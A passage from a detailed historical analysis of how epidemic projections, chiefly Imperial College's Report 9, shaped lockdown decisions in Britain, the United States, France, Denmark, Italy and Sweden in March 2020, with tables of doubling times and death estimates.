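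COBR met later that afternoon. Extracts from its minutes, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, give the reason for acting: "On the basis of the NHS capacity model, further action should be taken." They then list 35 confirmed deaths, another 20 not yet announced, and 55 patients in intensive care.

The extracts do not explain the term "NHS capacity model". It was probably not finished software, because SAGE had asked the Department of Health only that day to start comparing regional cases with local beds and ventilators, and to link those figures to the growth of the epidemic. More likely it meant the comparison in the weekend's slides between the modellers' estimates of demand and the health service's figures for beds. If so, Imperial's work was part of the discussion without being named. Nobody could have justified closing down social life with 55 patients in intensive care unless they believed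 a projection of how many there would soon be.

Report 9 came out at 5pm, after the meetings that settled the day's measures. That evening Johnson asked everyone to avoid pubs, clubs and theatres, to stop non-essential contact and travel, and to work from home where they could. He also asked whole households to stay at home for 14 days if one member fell ill. Vallance considers this close to a lockdown, except that it was voluntary, left schools open and did not oblige any business to close. The measures were also close to the strongest package in Report 9. The report did not model a compulsory lockdown and, according to Ferguson, uses the word "lockdown" only once.

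The people involved disagree about whether the policy had changed. Johnson told the public that the aim was still "to delay and flatten the peak of the epidemic", as Rev's *Boris Johnson Coronavirus Speech Transcript* (2020) records. Vallance also thinks the aim was the same. He sees it as having always been to stop the health service being overwhelmed, and thinks the new data had shown that only suppression would achieve it. He was convinced of this before he read Report 9, which confirmed his opinion.

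In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) recalls that the objective of keeping demand within hospital capacity came late. He says it had never been part of British pandemic planning, and that planners had assumed, sometimes without saying so, that doctors would ration care severely. In his account, SAGE might have settled on suppression a little sooner if ministers had told it at the outset that demand must not exceed surge capacity.

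Ferguson's version fits the events better. On 10 March he was still asking whether the cabinet could live with thousands of deaths a day, and nobody at SAGE asked the health service directly whether it could cope until 13 March. Ministers had already talked about easing the pressure on hospitals, but any lowering of the peak would have achieved that. Once coping meant keeping demand within about 5,000 intensive care beds, no form of mitigation was enough.

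### From advice to orders, 17 to 23 March

Over the following week the discussion narrowed to intensive care beds in London, where the epidemic was most advanced. On Wednesday 18 March Whitty sent Johnson and Hancock a paper called "Protecting London". The capital had 800 intensive care beds, and just over 100 of them held COVID-19 patients. If numbers doubled every five to six days, the beds would be full in 15 days, without allowing for the measures already in place. A reader could check this without a model, because going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, or 15 days at five days per doubling.

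SAGE reached a similar date, early April, and advised closing schools across the country as soon as practicable. Two days earlier it had described school closure as one of the less effective single measures. But Vallance told COBR that closing schools might cut cases by 10% to 15%, which could be enough to bring demand for intensive care below capacity. Schools would stay open for the children of essential workers, because about 15% of health service staff would otherwise have trouble getting to work. The modelling suggested that the closure would still have 60% to 70% of its full effect on contacts if attendance was kept between 10% and 20%. Johnson announced that evening that schools would close from Friday.

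Whitty and Vallance disagreed about what to do next. Vallance says he argued on 16 and 19 March that at least London needed a lockdown, and he recalls that Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, opposed doing anything more there. According to a note of a Downing Street meeting on 19 March, Whitty argued that the existing measures and the school closures would bring R below 1 if at least 75% of people complied. He also thought it was too late to keep London within its intensive care capacity, and worried that strict rules for London alone would send the wrong message to everyone else.

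By Friday 20 March, Imperial's informed guess of a 75% cut in contacts had become a target. The paper that COBR considered that day proposed new measures to close the gap between that figure and actual behaviour. Ministers had mixed early evidence on how people were behaving, and it was too soon for hospital figures to reflect Monday's advice. That night they closed pubs, restaurants, gyms and other leisure venues. The closures were nationwide partly to stop people travelling to areas where venues were still open.

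On Saturday ministers argued about the data. Whitty reported 335 patients in intensive care, 193 of them in London, and said that these figures alone were no reason to revisit Friday's decision. Vallance gave the modellers' view that numbers were doubling in slightly under five days. Somebody objected that deaths and intensive care cases were not rising at that rate. The minutes also record a warning of 1,200 cases within five or six days, which, starting from 335, means doubling about every three days. Vallance said that London would run out of intensive care beds in 15 days on the central projection, and in nine at worst.

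Late that night Ferguson wrote to Vallance and Whitty that he doubted London was achieving the 75%. He had only anecdotes, but no data contradicted them, and he thought the government might have to shut most shops within 24 to 48 hours. On Sunday Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, reported that the SPI-M-O modellers were "of one mind" that the whole country needed more measures immediately. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote privately to Johnson that shopping streets had been busy all weekend and that the public messages were failing.

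SAGE met on Monday 23 March and estimated that London could exceed its capacity within ten days. COBR then agreed to close non-essential shops, ban gatherings of more than two people and order everyone to stay at home except for a short list of purposes. Johnson announced this on television that evening to 27 million viewers. Although Report 9 had been public for a week, the evidence ministers discussed before this last step was the number of patients in London's intensive care units, a new estimate of how fast that number was growing, and reports of crowded streets.

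### How fast the epidemic was doubling

Vallance told the inquiry that SAGE did not recommend stronger measures on 10 March mainly because it did not know how widely the virus had spread or how short the doubling time had become. In July 2020 he had told a parliamentary committee that the advice changed in mid-March because the modellers saw the doubling time fall from six or seven days to three.

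The documents from those ten days give a different date for that discovery.

| Date in March 2020 | Who gave the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | SAGE minutes | 5–6 days |
| 16 | Vallance, at the press conference | About 5 days |
| 18 | SAGE minutes | 5–7 days |
| 18 | Whitty, in "Protecting London" | 5–6 days |
| 20 | SPI-M-O, for intensive care cases | 3–5 days |
| 20 | Whitty, to COBR | 4–5 days |
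| 21 | Vallance, to ministers | Slightly under 5 days |
| 23 | SAGE minutes, for intensive care patients | 3–4 days |

The estimated doubling time fell between 20 and 23 March, a week later than Vallance remembered and after the decisions on household quarantine, schools and pubs. On 13 March SAGE learned that there were more cases than it had thought, not that they were growing faster, and Vallance seems to have confused the two. Medley's email in the early hours of 15 March gives Vallance's account some support, since it shows that at least one senior modeller already thought transmission was faster than expected. But SAGE's minutes did not record that view, and on the evening of Monday 16 March Vallance was still telling the public that the doubling time was five days.

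The five-day figure went back to February, when Imperial used it to set the R0 of 2.2 in its modelling for SAGE, as Gog and Hollingsworth note. A group based in Manchester thought five days was far too long. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly confirmed cases rose in European countries before strict measures took effect. For each country they fitted an exponential curve to nine days of data, starting when the running total reached 20. Cases doubled every three days on average, ranging from 2.2 to 4.3 days. In Britain, the exponential growth rate was about 0.24 a day before the self-isolation advice of 13 March, which gives a doubling time of 2.9 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.24). Cases kept rising at that rate for about nine days after the advice.

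Confirmed cases are an imperfect measure of how fast an epidemic is growing, because they also rise when a country tests more people, and Britain was expanding its testing towards 10,000 a day. Pellis and colleagues argue that changes in testing were unlikely to distort the growth rate for more than a few days, or in so many countries at once. Admissions to hospital and intensive care in Italy, which depend less on testing policy, were also doubling every two to three days. The British cases used in their estimate date from before the weekend of 14 March, and the Italian figures for late February already indicated similarly fast growth.

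Ferguson later estimated that cases in mid-March doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days. He says this lies within the range that Report 9 explored, which is nearly right, because the report's R0 values corresponded to doubling times of 3.8 to 5 days. He attributes some of the extra speed to a mutation in the strain that dominated Europe's first wave. His estimate and the Manchester group's are closer to each other than either is to the five to six days in SAGE's minutes.

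### What a week's delay means

The table shows how much difference this makes. The third column repeats Whitty's calculation for London, from 100 patients to 800. The last column assumes that a lockdown makes infections decline at the same rate whenever it starts, so the infections still to come are proportional to the number on the day it starts.

| Doubling time | Growth in a week | Days until London's 800 beds are full | Later infections prevented by acting a week sooner |
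|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 15 | 62% |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 12 | 70% |
| 3.5 days | 4 times | 10.5 | 75% |
| 3 days | 5 times | 9 | 80% |

A government that thought the epidemic was doubling every five days would expect a week's delay to make it 2.6 times as large, but if the true doubling time was 3.5 days, it would become four times as large. These figures overstate the effect of the delay from 16 to 23 March, because the epidemic did not grow unchecked that week. Travel into London fell sharply after Johnson's first announcement, and Vallance thinks the voluntary measures may already have pushed R below 1.

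The third column matters more for judging the decisions. SAGE expected to wait two to three weeks before it could see the effect of any measure. Even with a doubling time of five days, a slow estimate that made the situation look less desperate than it was, London had only 15 days before its beds were full. If ministers had waited for proof that Monday's advice was working, they would probably have got it after that.

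Vallance blames the government for the week between the advice of 16 March and the order of 23 March. He points out that France's scientific council recommended a lockdown on 16 March and it became law the next day. The comparison is unfair to ministers as far as SAGE's collective advice goes. On 16 March SAGE asked for more distancing as soon as possible, and ministers announced it within hours. SAGE did not ask for the measures to be compulsory, and two days later it still expected them to have a significant effect if people complied. Vallance did press for more in private, three times in five days by his own account. But the email he and Whitty sent Cummings on the Sunday had left closing pubs and schools for later.

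### The inquiry's findings on these ten days

Hallett's inquiry concluded that the lockdown of 23 March was justified but should not have been necessary. It found that all four UK governments had clear and compelling advice to impose the lockdown, and that the loss of life would have been unacceptable without it. They were in that position because they had failed to act promptly (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). The inquiry thought that a lockdown might have been avoided if distancing, isolation of the sick and household quarantine had begun before 16 March (BBC News, *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*). It also estimated that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes*).

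The scientists also bear some responsibility. The BBC reported that the inquiry found containment had failed by 12 March, and that SAGE's experts had not advised a change because they did not know how far the virus had spread. This is only a partial explanation, because Ferguson had been nearly certain since late February that the virus was spreading in Britain. He had no measurement of how widely it had spread, and SAGE waited for one.

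Vallance told the inquiry that the scientists on SAGE had been "wrong" to believe they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer, according to the BBC. Their plan depended on starting each measure at the right point on the epidemic curve, but with the data they had, they could not tell to within a week where on the curve the country was. He now thinks one should act earlier, harder and more broadly than one would like.

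He doubts, though, that ministers could have ordered a lockdown much sooner. On the morning of 12 March Britain had 456 identified cases and eight deaths. Later in the year ministers had far better data and had seen what an uncontrolled wave could do. Yet they announced the second lockdown only when deaths had reached 388 a day, and the third at 896.

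## The American change of policy, 15 to 31 March 2020

A few hours after Johnson asked the British public to avoid pubs, Trump announced guidelines called "15 Days to Slow the Spread". He asked Americans to teach children at home where possible and to avoid groups of more than ten, discretionary travel, bars and restaurants (Good Morning America, 2020). On 29 March he extended the guidelines to 30 April. The influence of Imperial's projection of 2.2 million American deaths if no action was taken is much easier to trace in the extension than in the original guidelines, though many people credit it for both decisions.

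### What the task force drafted before Report 9 arrived

The White House received an early copy of Report 9 on Sunday 15 March. Talking Points Memo's *READ* (2020) said the report had apparently "jump-started" Trump's response, and Axios' headline, *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020), made a similar claim about both governments. There was some evidence for this. American officials told The New York Times that the report had influenced the White House to strengthen its measures, according to a summary by KFF, a health policy organisation. Birx also mentioned new results from a British model at Monday's briefing.

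Deborah Birx drew advice from the model rather than a death toll. A New York Times story, *White House takes new line after dire report on death toll* (2020), quotes her saying that the most important thing was for the whole household to quarantine for 14 days if one member became infected, because this "stops 100% of the transmission outside of the household". But Ferguson's team assumed that only half of affected households would comply. The CDC had already recommended the measure for severe pandemics in its 2007 guidance.

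By then the task force had been working on the guidelines for most of a week. Its agenda for 10 March included "broader community mitigation measures", the first such entry that congressional staff had found, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Deborah Birx* (2021). Italy had just locked down, first in the north and then nationwide, and Birx thought the United States was about ten days behind. She recalls that the task force spent the week combining European data with results from several modelling groups, and listing things that every American could do. Ferguson said he had shared his projections with the task force about a week before publication, so Imperial's numbers may have contributed to this work, but Report 9 itself came out too late to have started it.

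Much of the country was also closing without waiting for the White House. On 11 March the National Basketball Association suspended its season, and Trump restricted travel from Europe. Ohio announced a statewide school closure the next day, and many other states soon followed. On 15 March Ohio and Illinois ordered bars and restaurants to stop serving customers on the premises, and the CDC advised against gatherings of 50 or more people for eight weeks. On 16 March several counties around San Francisco ordered residents to stay at home. The S&P 500 share index fell 12% that day, its largest one-day fall since 1987. In February Trump had complained that Messonnier was frightening the markets, but by mid-March playing down the virus was no longer keeping share prices up.

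Birx had realised that the states held most of the powers she wanted to use. She saw the guidelines as "blanket permission" for governors to act aggressively. She recalls no opposition to them in the White House, and never heard anyone specifically discuss a national stay-at-home order. She cut the CDC's recommended limit on gatherings from 50 people to ten because she thought this would restrict them to one or two households.

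Birx says the 15-day period was one day longer than the CDC's highest estimate for a cycle of transmission. It did not come from Report 9, which projected that suppression would last until there was a vaccine. Birx says the aim was to stop people who were already infected from passing the virus on. That could work only if they didn't infect the people they lived with, because anyone infected at home might still be infectious when the 15 days ended. The period was also too short to judge the results, since Ferguson's team expected a measure to take two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers.

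Birx did not expect 15 days to be enough. A review on Econlib, an economics website, quotes her memoir, in which she recalls trying to work out how to extend the shutdown as soon as the administration had agreed to it. The reviewer, who had taken the 15 days at face value, calls this "a very disturbing admission". Her account also means that she wanted a longer shutdown before she had gathered the projections she used to argue for one.

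### From Easter to 30 April

Trump wanted to reopen the country. On 24 March, eight days after Imperial published Report 9, he said that flu killed an average of 37,000 Americans a year and that the country did not shut down for it. He also said he would love to have the country open by Easter, which fell on 12 April. *Trump and the Coronavirus Death Projections*, by FactCheck.org, records these remarks. The next day, according to a White House (2020) transcript, he still said that large sections of the country could probably go back much sooner than others.

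Trump could not have reopened the whole country himself, because California and New York had already ordered residents to stay at home and only their governors could lift those orders. But if the federal guidelines had lapsed, governors would have found it harder to keep restrictions, and those who had not yet imposed any would have had less reason to do so.

Birx says she first heard about the Easter target at a public briefing and was worried. She was already preparing the case for another 30 days, which took her between five and ten days. For the first guidelines, she said, "we had cartoons", because there was too little American data. By now the testing companies Abbott and Roche were sending her daily results from their machines. About half of the tests at hospitals in New York and parts of northern New Jersey were positive, as were about 40% in New Orleans. Birx took this to mean that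 most infections were going undetected.

Cases in New York City were rising almost as steeply as they had in Italy. Birx's team adjusted for population and estimated what would happen if 10 or 25 other metropolitan areas followed the same course. The team also brought 12 to 14 modelling groups together for more than a day to go through the assumptions and weaknesses of their models. Fauci, Robert Redfield of the CDC and Stephen Hahn of the Food and Drug Administration met regularly with Birx, and all four agreed that the country needed at least another 30 days. Some of them preferred to ask for 15 days at a time, but Birx thought a single request for 30 would better convey how serious the situation was.

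Trump announced the extension in the Rose Garden on Sunday 29 March. *Trump warns Americans to brace* (Madhani, Freking and Alonso-Zaldivar, 2020) called it an "abrupt reversal", since he had spent much of the previous week hoping for full churches at Easter. In the White House (2020) transcript, Fauci says that he and Birx went over all the data and that the president accepted their advice. When asked about a possible million cases and 100,000 deaths, Fauci says that the idea of so many cases "played a role in our decision". No comparable public statement ties the guidelines of 16 March to a projected number of cases or deaths.

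Fauci did not want people to rely too heavily on the projections. He told reporters that a model is only as good as its assumptions, and that he preferred to watch the data as they came in and do everything possible to slow the spread.

### The chart of 31 March

Two days later Birx showed the public what she called a "large blue mountain", a tall curve representing 1.5 to 2.2 million American deaths with no measures. A much lower, stippled curve represented 100,000 to 240,000 deaths with measures. Shear, Crowley and Glanz (2020), in *Coronavirus may kill 100,000 to 240,000 in US despite actions, officials say*, described these figures as the administration's first official estimate of the death toll. Birx and Fauci had both mentioned similar numbers in public on 29 March, but in the weeks before that they had resisted making a prediction because they thought they had too little reliable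 data.

The slide was another version of the "flatten the curve" chart. Birx said in 2021 that she believed the picture came from a CDC or other public website explaining the idea. The death tolls came from modellers at Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern, Imperial and elsewhere, but nobody had calculated the curves to match them. If the area under each curve had represented deaths, the lower curve would have needed about a tenth of the taller one's area.

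At least one reporter took the shapes literally. Because the lower curve stretched further to the right, he asked whether deaths would continue for much longer. Birx replied that the curves were "a generic picture" of an epidemic with and without measures (White House, 2020). Pearce had tried to prevent this misunderstanding when she redrew the chart for The Economist in February.

The word "mitigation" caused another problem. The table lists the American death estimates in circulation at the end of March.

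| Who gave the estimate | Deaths | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Report 9 | 2.2 million | Nothing |
| Report 9 | 1.1 to 1.2 million | Isolate cases, quarantine households and protect older people |
| IHME | About 84,000 by early August | Keep strict distancing in place everywhere |
| Birx, 29 March | 80,000 to 160,000, perhaps 200,000 | Continue the existing measures, and follow them better in every city |
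| White House, 31 March | 100,000 to 240,000 | "Full mitigation" |

Report 9's estimates implied that keeping American deaths to 240,000 or fewer would require suppression. The White House nevertheless called its measures "mitigation" and illustrated them with a curve that people associated with slowing the virus. Johnson had caused the same confusion on 16 March, when he described a policy close to suppression as flattening the peak.

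It was also unclear how much effort the lower range assumed. Birx first told reporters that it did not assume every American would do everything right, so the country could do better. Later in the briefing, a reporter asked for the lowest estimate with full mitigation, and she replied that 100,000 to 200,000 "was full mitigation". CBS News' *Trump predicts "hell of a bad two weeks" ahead* reported the full-mitigation assumption. If it was right, 100,000 deaths was close to the best the country could hope for.

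### How IHME's model worked

Birx's next slide showed a forecast of deaths over time from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington led by Christopher Murray. IHME did not model how people infect each other. It took the curve of deaths from places where the epidemic had already peaked, and fitted a similar curve to the deaths recorded so far in each American state. At first, the only such place was Wuhan. The curve for daily deaths was a bell:

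d(t) = d_peak × e^(−(t − t_peak)² / 2σ²)

Here d(t) is the number of deaths on day t, d_peak is the highest daily number, t_peak is the date it occurs, and σ sets the width of the bell. With this formula, the growth rate falls by the same amount each day until it reaches zero at the peak, and deaths then fall exactly as fast as they rose. IHME fitted the S-shaped running total of deaths per head.

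Many different bell curves fit the early part of an epidemic about equally well, so a few weeks of rising deaths in a state gave little evidence of when the peak would come. IHME therefore relied on the timing in Wuhan, adjusted for how soon each state had introduced measures such as school closures and stay-at-home orders.

The forecast is very sensitive to that date. Suppose a state has 100 deaths a day and the number is doubling every three days. If the peak is 14 days away, the formula gives about 500 deaths on the worst day and 9,500 in total from now on. If the peak is 21 days away, it gives about 1,130 on the worst day and 26,700 in total, nearly three times as many. Shear and colleagues report that critics objected to the comparison with Wuhan because American restrictions were generally looser. Looser restrictions would probably mean a later peak and a slower decline. Birx told reporters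 that deaths would fall more slowly than they had risen, which a single bell curve does not allow.

Transmission models such as SIR and CovidSim calculate the date of the peak, and modellers can change the number of contacts to see how that date moves. IHME's researchers had to base the peak on places that had already had one. They could not have produced the tall curve on Birx's first slide, because no country had been through an unchecked epidemic. They also could not calculate what would happen if the United States reopened at Easter. The forecast on their website assumed full social distancing through May, a month beyond the extension Trump announced.

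The method had some advantages in late March. It did not require estimates of R or the infection fatality ratio, both of which were uncertain, and deaths were a more reliable measure than cases while tests were scarce. IHME also published a curve with dates for every state, with estimates of the hospital beds and ventilators each state would need.

Birx later played down the role of IHME's model, saying that it was only one of about a dozen behind the White House's range and that she showed its chart because no other group had a website with graphics she could use. On 29 March she had said that IHME's team, working separately, "ended up at the same numbers" as her own. The public could easily have thought the model had a larger role. By 8 April its forecast had fallen to 60,000 deaths, and CNN's *U.S. Coronavirus Death Toll Tops 14,000* (2020) called it "a White House model".

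The forecast may have influenced the decision mainly through the date of the peak. Birx pointed to IHME's curve when she said that deaths would peak within two weeks, and Trump had said on 29 March that Easter could be the peak. It would have been hard for him to reopen the country on the day he expected the most deaths. The curve also fell almost to zero by the summer, so another month of restrictions seemed to be enough. Report 9, by contrast, projected new waves until a vaccine arrived. Birx recalls that discussions about a severe autumn began only in late April or early May.

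### A number that was two weeks old

Trump presented the estimate of 2.2 million deaths as new. "First time I've heard that number", he said on 29 March, and the next morning he told Fox News that the answer had come in the day before. The figure had been public for almost two weeks. On 13 March The New York Times had reported CDC scenarios of 200,000 to 1.7 million American deaths, and Navarro had warned the president of one to two million in a February memo. Maciej Boni, an epidemiologist at Pennsylvania State University, told CIDRAP when Report 9 came out that he and his colleagues had been saying the same thing for three weeks.

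Trump may not have heard the figure before, or he may have heard it and not taken it in. He also had a reason to call it new, because that explained why he had changed his mind since Tuesday. His own account is unclear, since he also said Birx and Fauci had been talking to him about the question "for a long time".

Birx's testimony doesn't settle the matter. She said that she had prepared graphs of exponential growth for Pence to take to Trump before the first guidelines, and that in later meetings Trump understood her graphics and asked intelligent questions. But a graph of rising cases doesn't by itself show how many people might die. When congressional staff asked how she had won approval for the extension, her lawyer cited executive privilege, which protects a president's private discussions with advisers, and stopped her from answering.

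Trump's use of the number is better documented. Some people had been telling him to "ride it out", and he said he had thought about it himself. He took the 2.2 million as the number of deaths that would result. He also used it as a flattering standard for his own performance, saying that if deaths were held to between 100,000 and 200,000, "we all, together, have done a very good job". He added that the figure made him feel better about the $2.2 trillion relief law he had signed two days earlier.

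A president may not have considered an estimate even after it has been in the newspapers for two weeks. Trump took up this one when two advisers he trusted presented it as the answer to a question he was already asking and asked for 30 more days. Advisers in that position have a great deal of influence. In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Excerpts from Transcribed Interview with Dr. Deborah Birx*, Birx said of the autumn of 2020 that people without her experience were "very much reliant on your interpretation" of complicated numbers.

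### The scenes from New York's hospitals

Another explanation is that Trump changed his mind because of what he saw on television. Near the end of the 29 March briefing, he talked about Elmhurst Hospital in Queens, close to where he grew up. He said he knew the colour of the building and the size of its windows. He said he had spent the past week watching pictures of body bags in its hallways and freezer trucks arriving to collect the dead, and had never seen anything like it in his own country. He also mentioned a friend who was in a coma a day after going into hospital. He spoke about Elmhurst and friends in comas again on 31 March.

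The timing supports this explanation. On 24 March, eight days after the 2.2 million figure was published, Trump was still arguing for reopening by Easter. Elmhurst became national news the next day, after 13 patients died there in 24 hours, and he dropped the Easter target four days later. However, Birx was finishing her case for the extension in the same few days, so the dates alone can't separate the two influences.

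The pictures from Queens do less to explain why the extension covered the whole country. Trump said that he had asked about relaxing the rules in Nebraska, Idaho and Iowa, and that Birx and Fauci had given him "a pretty strong look". On 28 March he had publicly considered a quarantine for New York and parts of its neighbouring states. If only the scenes from New York had moved him, he might have settled for restrictions there. To keep them everywhere, he had to believe that other cities could have outbreaks like New York's, which Birx's charts were designed to show. On one chart, New Jersey's curve rose almost as steeply as New York's, with the other states far below.

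The New York Times reported on 30 March that polls had also helped to persuade Trump, because most voters wanted the restrictions to continue. The relief law had also made another month of closures easier to afford. The White House still left compulsory orders to the states. On 31 March Trump said he would let governors decide unless he saw "something obviously wrong", according to Michigan Public's *Coronavirus Task Force Details 'Sobering' Data Behind Its Extended Guidelines*. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, did not tell residents to stay at home until 1 April.

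The projections and the hospital scenes probably reinforced each other. When Trump explained on 31 March what 2.2 million deaths would have meant, he talked about people dying on aeroplanes and in hotel lobbies. Two weeks earlier, the aides' whiteboard in Downing Street had similarly shown people dying in corridors.

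## How much of the change the projections caused

Imperial's projections do not seem to have been the main reason governments restricted daily life. Italy and Denmark waited no longer than countries that had seen the projections, though they had not seen them themselves, and Sweden saw them but did not act on them. France fits that explanation better, though its advisers relied on results that Ferguson shared privately several days before Report 9 was published.

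### Italy and Denmark

Italy locked down a cluster of northern towns on 22 February, much of the north on 8 March and the whole country on 9 March. *Domesticating models* (Engelmann, Montgomery and colleagues, 2022), a study of the British press, calls the last of these the first nationwide lockdown of the pandemic. By 11 March Italy had recorded 12,462 cases and 827 deaths. Hospitals in Lombardy were already failing, so Italian ministers did not need a British simulation to know that hospitals could fail.

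Denmark is the more surprising case. On the evening of 11 March, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that schools, universities and day care would close and that public employees without critical jobs would go home. Denmark had 514 confirmed cases and no reported deaths. The political scientist Jørgen Grønnegård Christensen led an expert panel that examined the decision for the Danish parliament. The panel found in 2021 that the health authorities had not recommended such a broad closure. The decision came from the prime minister's office, which justified it as a precaution.

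Danes could still leave home freely. CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre, reports that between winter and spring 2020, visits to green spaces doubled in Denmark but halved in France, where people needed a certificate to leave home. Denmark acted earlier than Britain but never went as far as France. Its example shows that a government could act before its hospitals filled and without Report 9, if its leaders were willing to go beyond their experts' advice.

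### France

President Emmanuel Macron set up a scientific council on 10 March and met it on 12 March. The council began its opinion that day with Italy's death toll (Conseil scientifique COVID-19, 2020). It then noted that France had 2,281 cases and 48 deaths, that cases were doubling every four to five days, and that intensive care units in Paris, Alsace and the north were admitting more and more patients, each likely to stay about three weeks.

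Its estimate of deaths was simple arithmetic. If at least half the population caught the virus and 0.5% to 1% of those infected died, France would lose "hundreds of thousands" of people. With exactly half of its 67 million inhabitants infected, between 168,000 and 335,000 would die.

The council used Imperial's model to judge the milder measures. It cites a run of the model, a "personal communication" from Ferguson, to illustrate why school closures, isolation of the sick, bans on gatherings and home working would lower the peak too little to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des scénarios qui ont provoqué des changements de politiques*, Le Monde reported Ferguson's figures for France as 300,000 to 500,000 deaths with no measures, and 30,000 to 100,000 intensive care beds needed at the peak, compared with the roughly 5,000 France had.

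The council wrote that models could in no case be the sole basis for a decision, and that past models had often exaggerated deaths. It took these results seriously because it saw the French hospitals in the worst-hit areas, and Italy, as the first signs that the assumptions were coming true. (The published text carries both 12 and 16 March as its date, so the council may have written up some of this reasoning after the decision.)

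French officials also had much lower projections. Santé publique France's *Scénarios du nombre de décès, d'hospitalisations et d'admissions en réanimation* used cases and deaths in Hubei up to 8 March to build three scenarios for France, with 1,290, 5,082 and 21,456 deaths. Even the highest is a fourteenth of Ferguson's lower figure. Geneviève Chêne, who ran the agency, took part in the council's discussion on 12 March. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, a critique of pandemic policy, criticises the greater weight given to alarming scenarios than to milder ones, and in France they did get more weight. But the council had a good reason for this, because China had locked down Hubei in January, and a projection based on Hubei's death toll therefore assumed the kind of measure that France had yet to adopt.

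Even so, on 12 March the council recommended measures short of a lockdown: closing schools and universities, isolating the sick, keeping over-70s largely at home and limiting social life. It had just written that such measures would probably not be enough, but it feared that people who did not yet feel in danger would not comply with anything stricter. Macron announced the school closures that evening, and two days later the government closed non-essential shops and meeting places.

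By 16 March the council had changed its mind. Its opinion of that day (Conseil scientifique COVID-19, 2020) called for a strict national lockdown "on the model of Italy". Cases had doubled in 72 hours, about 450 patients were in intensive care, and crowds had gathered in Paris and other cities over the weekend despite the new advice. The only modelling result the opinion cited was that people had to cut their contacts by at least 60%, the figure the formula 1 − 1/R0 gives for an R0 of 2.5. The opinion is timed at 5pm in Paris, an hour before Imperial published Report 9. Macron announced the lockdown that night.

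Some French scholars give Imperial a larger role. Social Science Space's *The Covid Pandemic in France* (2022), a review of two French books on the crisis, says the key event appears to have been the Institut Pasteur's endorsement of Imperial's modelling. French scientists at first distrusted the model's inputs and programming, but had nothing else ready to use. Simon Cauchemez, who led the institute's modelling and had once worked with Ferguson at Imperial, sat on the council. The endorsement led officials to compare the expected number of patients with France's stocks of masks, tests and beds, and they found that the capacity assumed in their emergency plans no longer existed.

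The two opinions suggest that the council concluded from Imperial's results that moderate measures would fail, and decided to stop trying them because of the crowded weekend and the rising number of patients.

### Sweden

Sweden's Public Health Agency read Report 9 and doubted it. For *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*, Olofsson (2025) interviewed senior officers at the agency and studied transcripts of its press briefings. Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, recalls in his memoirs that too little was known about the disease in mid-March to trust the model's values. One officer thought the modellers had chosen the more extreme values for their inputs and so got extreme results.

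The agency had also tried its own influenza models, using values of R from countries with active outbreaks. They produced a huge early epidemic that did not resemble the data from Wuhan or Lombardy, so the agency put them aside. This was a weak reason to reject them, because both places had locked down, and an epidemic cut short by a lockdown should look smaller than a projection of an unchecked one. Santé publique France's scenarios had the same flaw.

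Sweden kept to its existing pandemic plan. It moved upper secondary schools and universities to remote teaching in mid-March and limited gatherings to 50 people at the end of the month, but relied mostly on voluntary distancing. The Swedish government traditionally does not interfere in its agencies' work, so one agency's doubts had far more influence than they would have had in London.

In April, a team of Swedish academics adapted Imperial's type of model to Sweden and projected 96,000 deaths by 1 July without a rapid lockdown and 40,000 with one. The Spectator Australia reports that this team expected intensive care to peak at more than 20,000 patients, and that another Swedish team expected more than 16,000. The public health agency was planning for a worst case of about 1,700 patients. On 14 April, 22 researchers wrote in an open letter that the agency's officials had no talent for predicting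 the epidemic, and told the government to take control from the agency, but the policy did not change.

The agency did use models. *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden* (Gerlee, Jöud and colleagues, 2022) lists an estimate of hospital bed needs that the agency published on 20 March, four days after Report 9. A month later the agency published a forecast based on tests of 707 people in Stockholm, 18 of whom were positive. It estimated that 26% of the region's population would have been infected by 1 May and that infections would soon peak and decline. It did not estimate deaths. Olofsson finds that this forecast shaped Swedish expectations far more than the Imperial-style models did. The forecast came from the agency in charge and gave it no reason to change its policy.

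### The countries compared

The table sets these decisions beside the two British ones.

| Country and date | Situation at home | Imperial's results | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 9 March | 827 deaths by 11 March | Unpublished | National lockdown |
| Denmark, 11 March | 514 cases, no reported deaths | Unpublished | Schools closed, many public employees sent home |
| France, 12 March | 48 deaths by 11 March | Shared privately | Schools and universities closed |
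| Britain, 16 March | 55 deaths, 55 patients in intensive care | Shared privately, then published | Voluntary distancing |
| France, 16 March | About 450 patients in intensive care | Shared privately | National lockdown |
| Britain, 23 March | 335 patients in intensive care on 21 March | Published | National lockdown |
| Sweden, from 16 March | Fewer than 10 deaths on 16 March | Published, but the agency doubted them | Mostly voluntary distancing |

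Imperial's projections were neither necessary for early action, as Denmark shows, nor sufficient for it, as Sweden shows. But the countries' decisions were not independent, because every government on the list after Italy had watched Italy, and each new lockdown made the next one easier to defend.

Britain and France have populations of about the same size, so they can be compared more closely. Britain had 335 intensive care patients on 21 March. If that number doubled every three to five days, it would have reached about 440 to 530 by the evening of the lockdown. France had about 450 when it ordered its own. Both governments therefore ordered a lockdown only when they had roughly the same number of patients in intensive care, although French advisers had known Imperial's results for at least four days and British advisers for just over a week. This could be a coincidence, and the two countries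 may not have counted patients in the same way, but it suggests that even with the projections, the governments still needed to see pressure on hospitals before they acted.

### What people did before the orders

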